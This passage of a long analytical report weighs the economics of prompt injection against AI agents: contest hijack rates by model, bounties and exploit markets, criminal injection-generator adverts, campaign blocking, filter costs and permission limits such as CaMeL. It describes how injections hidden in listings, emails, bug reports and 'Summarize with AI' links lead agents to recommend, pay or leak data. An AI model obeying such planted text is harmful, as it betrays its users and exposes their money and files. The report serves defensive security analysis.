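|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | about 530 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | about 530 |
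| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% | 32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% | 15 |
| The weakest model in the contest | 14.29% | 7 |

Anthropic switched off the extra protections in its own products, while other companies' models ran as sold, including any safeguards. The comparison therefore doesn't favor the Claude models. All the rates are probably lower than they would have been under looser rules, because each contestant could score only once per scenario against each model, even with a reliable injection, but could fail any number of times.

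The results also complicate the earlier finding that agents are easiest to hijack when they operate a computer through the screen. In this contest, attackers succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 3.3% of attempts when it was coding and 0.45% when it was operating a computer. The contest included only three computer scenarios, and it seems the choice of scenario can matter as much as the kind of task.

Gray Swan opened a contest on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The prize pool was 7.5 times that of the contest Dziemian and colleagues studied. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. Contestants could use their own AI agents as long as a person supervised them.

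A larger pool doesn't by itself show that the models have become harder to break. If the new money attracts attempts at the earlier rate of 15 cents each, it will pay for two million of them. Those attempts would produce about 3,800 successes at $80 each if the model breaks once in 530 attempts, or about 286,000 at roughly $1 each if it breaks once in seven.

The sponsors' $300,000 is about 150 times the estimated total that OpenAI's safety programme had paid for its six reports. Developers can train and test with a large, varied collection of injections, even if no single injection would justify a patch. They need bounties to find the rarer flaws that exist only in a finished product, which a contest's simulated agents would never reveal.

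### Can a reward measure security?

In 2002 Stuart Schechter, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed using rewards to measure how secure a piece of software is. A company offers a standing reward for any new flaw and raises it until someone claims it. If nobody claims $5,000, finding a new flaw must cost more than $5,000, since otherwise someone would have done it for the profit. If somebody claims the reward at $8,000, the cost is at most $8,000. Customers could then use the rewards to compare the security of two products without trusting either maker's assurances.

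The reasoning depends on a condition for the finder that resembles the broker's.

> chance of payment × expected reward > cost of finding and documenting the flaw

An unclaimed reward shows only that, for everyone who considered trying, finding a flaw would cost more than the expected payment. OpenAI's safety programme pays a maximum of $7,500. If recent finders received $250 and half of good reports are accepted, a researcher can expect $125 for a good report. If researchers with that expectation submitted nothing, this would show only that a qualifying flaw costs them more than $125 to find, which is far below the $7,500 maximum.

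A programme's scope also limits what an unclaimed bounty shows. If the programme excludes jailbreaks, unreliable injections and problems without a clear fix, its bounty can go unclaimed even when all three are common. Legal risk can also leave a bounty unclaimed, because an honest finder who strays outside the rules may lose the reward or face a lawsuit. A criminal ignores the rules and so may find the same flaw at lower cost. A finder may also have other options, such as selling the flaw to a broker.

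The simplest explanation for an unclaimed reward may be that few people tried. A company could make its reward more informative by publishing how many people looked and for how long. Gray Swan's contests come close to this by recording every attempt. Half a million failed attempts against one model would be much better evidence of security than a large reward that nobody has noticed.

In November 2026, the security company Cato Networks offered $10,000 to each of the first three people to defeat AgentSense, a tool that monitors AI agents and tries to stop them from obeying untrusted text. The offer looks like a small version of Schechter's test. 商傳媒's *資安業者懸賞萬美元徵求駭客破解AI防護工具* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says Cato will use any weaknesses found to improve the product.

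A quick claim would show that at least one person could defeat AgentSense for less than about $10,000 of effort, unless that person did it mainly for fame. The absence of a claim would show much less, because competition lowers the amount each person can expect to win. If ten equally skilled people expect to succeed, each has only a 30% chance of finishing in the first three, so the offer is worth $3,000 to each. Once three people have won, the offer pays nothing for a fourth weakness, however serious. A standing reward would keep people testing the product as both it and the attackers changed.

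Rewards that people claim cheaply are firmer evidence, because they prove that successful attacks exist. Croft reports in *Agent Red-Teaming* that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents in Gray Swan's 2025 contest and succeeded about 62,000 times. The prizes totaled $171,000, or about $2.76 per success, so those agents were not expensive to break under the contest's conditions.

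Small differences in price mean little. The 2025 contest took about 29 attempts per success and the one Dziemian and colleagues studied took about 31, so the average difficulty was almost the same. Yet the later contest paid $4.63 per success, about two-thirds more, because its organisers put more money into the prize pool for each attempt. Attempts per success is the better measure for comparing models, and prices are informative mainly when they differ by a factor of ten or more.

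### Are OpenAI's terms too strict?

The forum essay argues that OpenAI asks too much when it requires an injection to work at least half the time. Some flaws can do serious damage even if they work in only one situation. In the broker case, the agent obeyed the injection in only 40% of the cases where it could have worked, so the injection would fail OpenAI's test even though it made a profit.

In OpenAI's defence, engineers can't easily fix a problem that happens only occasionally, or tell whether a fix has worked. According to the essay, OpenAI also makes exceptions for partial or occasional successes if their impact is high and the researcher can show that they were not flukes.

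The cost of computing is a weak reason for the 50% threshold. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing an injection work at least once needs five runs if it works half the time and 149 if it works 2% of the time. At 20 cents per run, the first test costs $1 and the second about $30. Staff time is the more serious expense, because someone has to set up the test and decide whether the result is harmful. OpenAI could reduce that expense by asking people who report less reliable injections to submit a record of every attempt, including failures. The essay suggests that language models could also grade submissions, which would help with the many worthless reports.

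The essay gives three possible explanations for why only six people had earned a reward. The first, which it treats as most likely, is that OpenAI's products are already hard to attack. The others are that too few people know about the programme and that OpenAI is interpreting the rules narrowly to save money. The live bounty in Anthropic's system card is some evidence against the first explanation, at least for the model itself, because attackers needed only about 32 attempts per success against GPT-5.5. The filters and permissions around the model in OpenAI's products could still stop most of those attacks. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing how many reports it receives and why it rejects them, which would also help researchers decide what to look for.

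## Is there a market for attacks on AI agents?

A researcher who thinks $250 is too little for a flaw in an agent can look for another buyer. Some buyers of phone and browser flaws advertise prices in the millions. The only public evidence of a similar market for agents is a handful of adverts for injection tools, priced from about $150 a month, with no confirmed sale. Injections may be too hard to trade, or the trade may be hidden.

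### How people sell ordinary exploits

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to break into it. The most valuable exploits are zero-days, which rely on a flaw that the program's maker doesn't know about. Researchers can sell them to a broker, who resells them, often to governments that want to get into someone's phone. *What Is a Bug Worth?* cites two former brokers who put the broker's commission at about 15% to 17%. Government buyers pay the most, but they require exclusivity and expect the seller to keep the exploit working.

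Buyers want exclusivity because a zero-day loses much of its value once the product's maker learns of the flaw and patches it, and every extra person who knows about the flaw adds to that risk. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), an account from inside the trade, explains that buyers pay on the assumption that only they and the supplier know.

Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege* collects public price lists. These are one large exploit broker's offers as of early 2026.

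| Target | Offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by the victim | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phone, with no action by the victim | $5 million |
| Safari, after one click | $2.5 million to $3.5 million |
| Chrome on a phone, after one click | $2 million to $3 million |
| Word or Excel | $500,000 |
| Outlook | $300,000 |
| Office firewalls and routers | up to $100,000 |

Trend Micro also runs hacking contests, after which the product's maker receives details of the flaw and can patch it. The prizes for breaking into a phone are $150,000 to $250,000, so the exploit broker offers 20 to 40 times as much. Trend Micro attributes the premium to secrecy. For home routers, the broker offers only two to five times as much as the contests.

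These are offers, and actual sales seldom become public. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks leaked invoices and government disclosures well above price lists as evidence of exploit prices, and forum adverts below price lists. Some of the best evidence comes from the prosecution of an executive at an American defence contractor, who stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian exploit broker between 2022 and 2025.

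According to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, his first contract was for about $240,000 and a later one was for $2 million. The buyer generally paid part of the price after checking that the code worked, and the rest only if it kept working. A $500,000 contract from June 2025 promised $300,000 up front and two later payments of $100,000. If there was a 30% chance of a patch before each later payment, that contract was worth about $419,000 to the seller on average:

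> $300,000 + (0.7 × $100,000) + (0.7 × 0.7 × $100,000) = $419,000

The contracts promised him more than $4 million in total, and court papers confirm upfront payments of just over $1.3 million. Security Affairs reported in 2023 that the same buyer had publicly advertised up to $20 million for phone exploits. We can't compare the figures directly because we don't know from the papers what the stolen tools attacked, but an advertised price is a poor guide to what a seller will receive.

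The contractor had meant to sell the tools only to the American government and its allies. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the contractor's loss at $35 million, far more than the thief is known to have received.

### What criminals advertise for use against agents

In mid-2026, people on closed criminal forums were advertising software that generates prompt injections for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. *Notes from Underground*, by Proofpoint, a security company that monitors such forums, puts the cheapest subscriptions at around $150 a month.

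An advert for an attack tool doesn't show that anyone will pay for it, and even a tool that sells may not work. Proofpoint saw examples of what the tools produce, so at least some of them exist, but it reports no sales and no cases of an agent following the injected instructions. It calls the methods experimental and says it is debatable whether an agent would follow the instruction in one of the PDFs. It also had not seen criminals use injections hidden in emails regularly or on a large scale. It guesses that criminals have little reason to change because tricking people still works so well.

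The subscription is expensive compared with searching for injections directly. A month costs $150, as much as finding 25 injections against Gemini 3.1 Pro at an estimated $6 each. The broker with the flat listing, who makes a profit of 5 cents per opening, would need 3,000 openings a month to cover it. Subscribers would mainly be paying to avoid setting up a search themselves.

Adverts for ordinary exploits are unreliable too. Kaspersky, another security company, counted 547 of them between January 2023 and September 2024, with an average price of $100,000 for exploits that run code on someone else's machine. But EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* notes that scams are common and the exploits are hard to verify. Virus Bulletin's *Dark deals*, a set of conference slides, describes a fraudulent exploit shop that took more than $6 million.

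Some exploits are advertised at suspiciously low prices. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records an advert for a complete iPhone exploit at $17,000 for exclusive use, or $900 to $3,000 without exclusivity. Anyone who could resell a working exploit of this kind for $5 million would profit from buying every one advertised at $17,000, even if only one in 290 were genuine. Either the seller couldn't reach buyers who pay millions, or the exploit didn't work as advertised.

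A newer survey shows no sign of a trade in attacks on agents. BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, studied adverts for zero-day exploits from January to October 2026. The products that Antipov (2026) lists in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* include Windows, Outlook, website plugins and payment terminals, but no AI agents. Some deals closed within six hours, but the researchers give no independent confirmation that the exploits worked. CNews reports in *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) that 77% of the flaws on sale never received a public description, possibly because the products' makers never discovered them or because many of them never existed.

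### The trades in jailbreaks and stolen access

The trade in jailbreaks is better documented than the trade in attacks on agents, and the two are easy to confuse. Many jailbreaks are free. *Do Anything Now* (2023) examined 1,405 of them and described online communities where thousands of people shared and discussed such prompts. Sellers charge for services instead, and *Malla* (2024) studied listings for malicious AI services on nine underground marketplaces. Claremont Graduate University (2025) inspected the data that such products send and found that many just pass a jailbreak to OpenAI's models.

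A seller who offers a jailbroken model as a service gives customers answers without showing them the jailbreak, so they can't easily copy it. The seller can also replace the jailbreak when the developer blocks it. An injection is harder to sell this way because its text has to appear in an email or on a page where other people can find it.

Criminals also sell access to AI models through stolen accounts. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who supply stolen login sessions with software that checks whether the sessions still work. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that stolen keys power an automated hacking tool on sale in criminal forums, and that chatter about AI agents rose by 67%. Criminals also talk about using agents to attack other things, so that figure doesn't measure interest in hijacking agents.

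Attackers can still find injections more cheaply by using stolen accounts, because the account's owner pays most of the cost of each attempt, at least until they notice the charges.

### Why an injection is hard to sell

Buyers want to know that an injection works before they pay for it. But an injection is only text, so a buyer who has seen it can use it without paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962 for information in general, and exploit sellers face it too. Leaked emails between exploit sellers and a surveillance company showed a high level of distrust, according to Loeb (2016). Dealers cope by paying in instalments, leaving the money with a third party until both sides are satisfied, or taking disputes to an arbitrator. These arrangements make sense for a $500,000 exploit but may be too much trouble for a $500 injection.

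Even a buyer who pays for exclusive use of the instruction hidden in the flat listing can't keep it secret for long. Anyone who finds it can copy it, including a rival broker or the agent's developer.

An injection can also stop working without warning when the developer updates a filter or a model. A buyer should therefore pay no more than

> monthly gain / chance each month that the injection stops working

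If an injection earns $1,000 a month and has a 10% chance of failing each month, it lasts ten months on average and is worth up to $10,000. If the chance is 50%, it is worth up to $2,000.

Chance makes disputes between buyers and sellers harder to settle. Suppose a seller promises that an injection works half the time, and it works in three of the buyer's first ten tries. Even if the seller's claim is true, a result at least this bad would occur about 17% of the time. A hundred tries at 20 cents each would give a much clearer answer for around $20, but the developer might notice them. The buyer's income is even less informative, because low income could result from a bad injection or from badly chosen victims, and the buyer couldn't easily tell which.

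Finally, an injection can't sell for much more than it costs to find another one that does the same job. In the automated searches, finding one cost about $6 against Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1,300 against the best-hardened model. Few people will pay $10,000 for an injection they could replace for $6, even if it would earn them that much.

The hardest obstacle for a seller is probably that customers can search for working injections themselves. A subscription doesn't prevent this, but it helps with some of the other obstacles, because customers can start with a cheap month and receive new text when the old text stops working. That may be why the adverts Proofpoint found were for software that generates injections.

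### What could still fetch a high price

A reliable attack on a widely used agent might be much harder to replace. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, took its discoverers about three months to find, so a buyer could not have replaced it for $6. On the price list above, an Outlook exploit is worth $300,000, and a spy might pay a similar amount for an attack on an assistant that reads the target company's emails and files.

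In EchoLeak, the route for getting data out of Copilot was scarcer than the text that fooled the model. If such attacks are bought and sold, their price probably depends mostly on the route. They would then be similar to ordinary exploits, which people already know how to trade.

Bounties give another rough guess at the price. OpenAI's safety programme pays up to $7,500 for hijacking an agent. If exploit brokers paid the same premium for secrecy as they do for home router exploits, the attack would sell for $15,000 to $37,500. At the premium they pay for phone exploits, it would sell for $150,000 to $300,000. These estimates are so far apart that the price remains very uncertain.

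Sellers would struggle to guarantee exclusivity, because other people may find the same attack, as happened with one family of injections that GPT-Red discovered. Ordinary exploits increasingly have this problem too. d'Antoine calls a zero-day a "half-day" when AI models search the affected product so heavily that buyers must expect the zero-day to have a short life. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. Published exploit prices, some of which date from 2024, may therefore be out of date.

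### Why a missing price doesn't show a missing market

Nobody seems to have published the price of a finished injection, of exclusive rights to one, or of a complete attack on a particular agent. We also don't know whether anyone has paid the advertised $150 a month, or stayed subscribed after trying the software.

Serious sellers have good reasons to avoid publicity. A public advert for a zero-day can prompt the maker to look for the flaw, which neither buyer nor seller wants, according to the Virus Bulletin slides. Exploit brokers historically kept their price lists private, according to Fortune (2016). Trend Micro reports that most of China's once-open buying programmes are no longer public after changes in regulation. The defence contractor's executive sold exploits for three years, and we know his prices only because prosecutors caught him.

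Some of the trade may also be paid work. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more criminals offering to hire or team up with specialists who can use AI for them. These adverts don't mention attacks on agents in particular, but someone who hired such a specialist could get new injections whenever the old ones failed, without any of them appearing for sale.

Secrecy doesn't prove that a market for attacks on AI agents exists. If an exploit broker's public price list included an AI agent as a target, that would be good evidence of demand, though not of a sale. None of the lists that Trend Micro reproduced in April 2026 included one.

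## Can defenders block whole campaigns?

An injection that thousands of agents read is hard to hide from the company that runs those agents. If the company notices the same instruction arriving in many users' sessions, it can treat the attacks as one campaign and stop them together. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft describe ways of doing this, but they have published few figures, and apparently none showing how many of the attacks they stopped would otherwise have succeeded.

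### How a block raises the cost of each victim

In the invented example, the broker pays $300 for an injection. The listing is opened 200 times a day, which leads to four enquiries. Delivery costs 5 cents per opening, or $2.50 per enquiry.

> cost per enquiry = $2.50 + ($300 / number of enquiries before the block)

If the block comes after 30 days, the broker breaks even, having paid $5 each for 120 enquiries that earn $5 each. If it comes after three days, the broker has paid $27.50 each for only 12 enquiries.

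The provider first has to recognise the campaign. A single tenant sees at most one odd recommendation, but a provider can compare thousands of sessions and find the same sentence in many of them. Attackers do reuse text. In Gray Swan's contest, one contestant produced 63 near-identical attacks that worked.

Once staff have confirmed that the sentence is an injection, they can add it to the filter for every user, and the broker must at least reword it. Blocking the destination, such as the broker's enquiry form, hurts the broker more, because every listing that leads to the form stops earning money, whatever its wording. If the broker is using an account to practise, closing it can stop an attack before it has any victims. OpenAI says its monitors can catch people who test injections on its platform.

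Warning other companies matters because the broker's listing also reaches agents that the provider doesn't run. If the provider handles 40% of the openings and blocks the injection on the first day, the broker still gets 120 openings a day from other companies' agents and recovers the $300 after 50 days instead of 30. If the other companies block it too, the broker never recovers the money.

Like a patch, a block has to come sooner if the injection is cheap to replace, and sooner still if many agents read the injection each day.

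> time needed to recover the cost = cost of a new injection / profit per day

| Cost of a new injection | 200 openings a day | 10,000 openings a day |
|---|---|---|
| $300 (a new search) | 30 days | 14 hours |
| $30 (a rewording) | 3 days | 86 minutes |
| $1 (a very cheap rewording) | 2.4 hours | 3 minutes |

When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly (Fortune, 2025). The commentary in mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) called this "nice but irrelevant" because it only blocks yet another prompt. The programmer Simon Willison was more positive in a post with the same title (Willison, 2025). He noted that OpenAI can watch its entire user base, so a new attack should have little time to work, although its first victims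 would still suffer.

Either could be right, depending on the attack. A block within a day would ruin a broker who pays $30 for each rewording and gets 200 openings a day. If 10,000 agents read the text on the first day, a block within a day would come too late, and even a block within hours might.

### How repetitive are real injections?

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages, archived in October 2025, for phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They added about 3,300 more injections from two other search services, sorted them all by wording, and found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

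A provider could therefore block most of these injections with a short list of patterns. But a search for known phrases tends to find similar texts, so injections with unusual wording may be more common than they are in this collection. Few of the injections belonged to criminal campaigns. On the archived pages, site operators had placed 81% of the injections, often to spoil the output of automated readers or to stop those readers from copying the site. Across the whole collection, about 1,500 injections promoted a product, page or person, and 13 were attempts to extract secrets or an agent's instructions.

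Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. However, a page can stay online after it stops being useful to an attacker. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these injections, and the models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The commercial models obeyed in 5 of 800. These rates were low because most of the injections were too crude to work. Blocking played no part, since the researchers tested the models on their own.

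### What the providers have published

Google keeps a central catalogue of attacks, according to *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026). Staff add attacks from red-teaming, bug bounties and public reports, reproduce each one and check for duplicates. Software then generates variants for training the filters. For urgent threats, staff can change a setting to block a text pattern, which is faster than retraining. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) adds that its Gemini assistant removes links flagged by Google's Safe Browsing service and tells users when it has stopped an attack. Google also works with other companies through an industry coalition and disables the accounts of people who use its AI for malicious activity, though that covers far more than prompt injection.

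Gavish gives one figure, a 75% increase in the generation of artificial training data. This measures how much material Google can produce for training and testing its defences, not how many attacks those defences stop. Google also simulates attacks with each new defence switched on and off, which would measure the defence's effect in tests, but Gavish doesn't give the results.

According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company looks for attacks across all its users, imitates the methods it finds, and uses them to improve its models and filters. Its example is an update that gave every Atlas user a newly trained model. But OpenAI's own automated attacker had found the weakness that prompted the update, so the example doesn't show how quickly the company reacts to criminals.

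VentureBeat reports that OpenAI patches vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT agent within hours under a rapid remediation protocol. That would be far quicker than the four months Microsoft took to repair EchoLeak, which required changes to the product itself. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published repair times for individual incidents, so "within hours" is best read as a description of the process. Tech Digest reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether OpenAI's measures had measurably reduced successful injections.

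Microsoft (2026) found businesses using specially written links to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants. Clicking a "Summarize with AI" button opens an assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to favour the company in future. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, according to Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft: 'Summarize With AI' Buttons Used To Poison AI Recommendations*.

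This is close to the broker's scheme, and the links have features defenders can search for. Microsoft advises security teams to search email, Teams messages and records of clicked links for the telltale words, according to Swipe Insight's *Microsoft blocks AI recommendation poisoning attacks targeting Copilot assistant*. But the 50 prompts are attempts that Microsoft discovered, and they don't show how many people clicked, how many assistants followed the instructions or how many attempts Microsoft blocked.

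Security companies without an assistant of their own also find campaigns. In July 2026, Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026). In October, Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at both people and their AI assistants (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026). Warnings are especially useful for the payment scheme because cryptocurrency payments are hard to reverse, so an agent provider has to block the destination before the money leaves.

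### What it costs to screen bug reports

Blocking known campaigns works only after someone has spotted them, so providers also need to screen documents for new injections. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) measured the costs for an agent that reads bug reports and writes repairs. They used a small language model to write 51 hostile reports for private copies of five popular programming projects. Some reports asked for changes that would make the software insecure, and others aimed only to waste time and computing power. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, did what the attacker wanted in 46 of the 51 cases.

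| Step | Cost per report |
|---|---|
| Writing a hostile report | $0.0003 |
| Screening a report with the best filter, which caught 24 of the 51 (47%) | $0.0027 |
| Running the repair agent | $0.87 |

Przymus and colleagues conclude that the imbalance favours attackers, and for attacks meant to waste money, it clearly does. A thousand reports would cost the attacker 30 cents and the project $870, and the best filter caught only 2 of the 13 reports of this kind. Acting against the whole campaign is better here than filtering each report. If the project closes the sender's account after ten reports, it loses $8.70.

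The comparison is less useful for attacks meant to make the software insecure, because the $0.0003 covers only the text, and the attacker gains nothing until the project accepts the change and someone exploits it. Screening also adds only 0.3% to the cost of each repair the agent makes.

False alarms cost the project far more than screening. The best filter wrongly flagged 3 of 100 genuine reports, and a cheaper model flagged 34. If a programmer paid $50 an hour spends five minutes on each false alarm, a 3% rate adds about 12 cents to the cost of handling each genuine report, or 47 times the price of screening it. When the researchers asked the best model to answer in a fixed format, it wrongly flagged only one genuine report but caught just 18 of the 51 hostile ones. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

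Even a filter that misses half of all attacks can hurt an attacker who pays for delivery. If the broker's success rate fell by 47%, each opening would bring in 5.3 cents and cost 5 cents. The broker would then need 100,000 openings to recover the $300, up from 6,000.

### Slower checks that catch more

Some newer defences examine what the agent is about to do as well as what it has read. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every tool call before the agent makes it. The system repeats the agent's last step with a rewritten version of the outside text, which keeps the facts but weakens any instructions. If the agent no longer proposes the call, the outside text probably caused it, and the system blocks the call.

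The researchers compared defences in AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Success rates are shares of test cases, averaged over four fixed attacks, and times come from runs under one of those attacks.

| Defence | Time per task | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 seconds | 58% | 16.9% |
| PIGuard, a small filter | 6.7 seconds | 35% | 0.9% |
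| PromptArmor, a language model that removes injections | 21.1 seconds | 54% | 0.5% |
| AttriGuard | 32.4 seconds | 67% | 0% |

PIGuard made the agent faster, but only because it discarded so much text that the agent often couldn't finish the job. AttriGuard almost tripled the running time on Llama 3.3-70B, from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds, and roughly doubled the tokens the agent read, from about 23,000 to 45,000. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, the additional tokens would cost about 20 cents per task. On Gemini, the agent's token use rose by only 7%, partly because the undefended agent had wasted tokens on the attacker's tasks.

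For the extra expense, AttriGuard also gave some protection against adaptive attacks. Those attacks succeeded in 6.6% of test cases against it on Gemini, compared with 29.5% to 82% for the other defences that the researchers attacked this way. But AttriGuard doesn't cover attacks that only change what an agent writes, so it wouldn't stop the broker's injection from distorting a shortlist. A provider would still have to find and block the injected text.

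### When almost every alarm is false

A provider could save money by running a slow check only on documents that a cheap filter has flagged. The saving depends on how many harmless documents the filter flags. In an invented example, a provider screens 10 million documents, of which 100 are hostile, which is close to the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages. The filter catches 95% of the hostile documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

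> true alarms: 100 × 95% = 95
>
> false alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.1% = about 10,000

Only about one alarm in 106 is real, even though the filter correctly passes 99.9% of harmless documents. The best filter in the bug-report study has a 3% false-alarm rate and a 47% detection rate, so it would produce 300,000 false alarms and 47 true ones.

The next table adds costs, which are also invented. Screening costs a quarter of a cent per document, and a person paid $50 an hour takes five minutes to check an alarm. The slow check costs 20 cents, clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones.

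| What happens after an alarm | Total cost | Cost per hostile document stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The system discards the document | $25,000 | $260, plus 10,000 harmless documents lost |
| A person checks every alarm | $67,000 | $710 |
| The slow check runs first, then a person checks what remains | $28,000 | $310 |

The slow check removes most of the human work, and nearly all the remaining cost is for the first screening. That cost may still be too high. If only 2% of hostile documents would have succeeded, as with the broker's listing, stopping 95 of them prevents about two successes. Screening alone then costs about $13,000 per success prevented, compared with $10 in the earlier example, where one listing in forty was hostile. Screening everything for rare attacks makes sense only if a success does serious damage, or if the provider can use what it learns from one attack to help stop others.

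Campaign blocking provides this second benefit. If the 95 documents share one text, a person who confirms the first has dealt with all of them, and the system can search for more copies without a language model. Khodayari and colleagues searched their 1.2 billion pages for almost 4,000 phrases in about four weeks, using 50 parallel processes. At an assumed 10 cents an hour per process, this would have cost about $3,400. At the same cost per page, searching the 10 million documents would cost $28, while having a model read them would cost $25,000.

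Matches from a phrase search still need to be checked. Khodayari and colleagues' search wrongly flagged only about nine pages per million, but more than half of the pages it flagged were harmless. Most of the initial matches in Google's survey were harmless too. A provider that blocked every match would stop its agents from reading pages that merely discuss injections, including much of the advice on how to defend against them.

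### Will it work as well as spam filtering?

Email providers have long used central filters against bulk attacks. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware. At that rate, fewer than 1,000 of every million unwanted messages get through, so each delivered message costs the sender at least 1,000 times as much as it would without filtering. Suppose sending a million messages costs $10. Filtering then raises the cost per delivered message from a thousandth of a cent to at least one cent. Schemes that earn less than that per delivered message lose money, but more lucrative ones can still make a profit.

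Google's percentage counts blocked messages and doesn't measure what spammers earn. The spam network that Herley describes had modest earnings, which is consistent with huge volume bringing in little money. Filtering can't be the only reason, because most people who see spam ignore it.

Like spam, bulk injections have to reach many victims, so they tend to repeat text or lead to the same place. One provider can see many copies, which makes them easier to block. A filter could ruin the broker without matching Gmail's rate. Catching 95% of the listings would cut the broker's income to half a cent per opening, while each opening costs 5 cents. An attacker who pays nothing for delivery, such as someone posting false news for trading agents, would be harder to drive out.

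Agent providers also get less help from their users than email providers do. People recognise most spam that reaches them and can report it, so the provider learns what its filter missed, but the tenant with a distorted shortlist doesn't know anything went wrong. False alarms are harder to notice too, because a person can check a spam folder for a missing message but may never learn that an agent skipped a legitimate listing.

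The comparison fails completely when an attacker wants one particular victim. Suppose a spy expects to gain $10,000 from a company's confidential files and spends $1,300 on an injection that works the first time. The provider may find and block the text an hour later, but the spy has already made $8,700. The block protects other companies from the same text, which the spy may never have meant to use again. The provider also has no other copies to compare, because no other user receives the text.

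Central blocking also can't protect agents that no large provider supervises. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers sees only its own documents, and nobody else can update its filter. It could subscribe to a shared list of known injections and blocked destinations, as small email operators do for spam, but it would have to install and update the list itself. Using a large developer's model doesn't fully solve the problem. Cline's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, but Cline itself had to switch the agent off and cancel the stolen credentials.

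## What does it cost to limit what an agent can do?

A spy can use a hijacked agent to take a company's files before any provider recognises the attack, but only if the agent can open the files and send them somewhere. A company that limits its agents' powers accepts that some injections will succeed and tries to leave the attacker little to gain. The limits also work against new kinds of injection, because they don't depend on recognising the attack. The main drawbacks are that the agents can no longer finish some tasks and that people have to spend time approving actions.

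### Why limits work when injections are cheap

By the break-even formula, an attack pays when N × p × V is greater than F + N × c. If injections cost nothing to find, *F* is zero and the number of targets cancels out:

> the attack pays only if V > c / p

Suppose a thief emails false invoices to agents that pay bills. Each email costs 1 cent and one agent in 1,000 pays, so the thief spends an average of $10 on emails for each success. If the average invoice is for $500, the scheme is profitable. If agents can't pay a new recipient more than $5 without asking their owners, each success brings in at most $5, and the thief loses more money by sending more emails.

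Hardening agents lets the company set a higher payment limit. If hardening cuts the thief's success rate to one in 10,000, the thief needs more than $100 per success to make a profit, so agents can safely pay almost $100 without asking.

The limit has to be much tighter if delivery is free, as it is with false news aimed at trading agents. A thief who spends $300 on an injection and reaches a million agents at no further cost breaks even at 30 cents per success. Limits, like code changes, do little about the broker's flat listing, because the agent is supposed to recommend flats.

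### Giving an agent only what its job needs

The oldest kind of limit is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. A login alone doesn't achieve this because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it's allowed to do there. Cline's agent had to read and answer bug reports, but it could also run commands, which made a hijacking far more dangerous.

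Somebody has to decide which permissions each job requires, and a general-purpose agent does a different job every few minutes. A system called Progent has the agent's own model write a list of permissions for each task. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested this approach in AgentDojo's simulated tasks on 15 downloadable models, most of them small. Compared with no defence, Progent reduced successful attacks from 16.7% to 4.9% of test cases, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 59% to 44%. The models sometimes wrote permissions that were too loose or too tight.

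### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, keeps strangers' text out of an agent's decisions about what to do, and tracks where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice a plumber emailed.

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program: find the plumber's email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
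2. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the amount and account number, another model reads the email and returns them. This model has no tools, so it can't carry out any instructions it finds there.
4. The software labels both values with their source and with who may read them. Anything calculated from them gets labels too.
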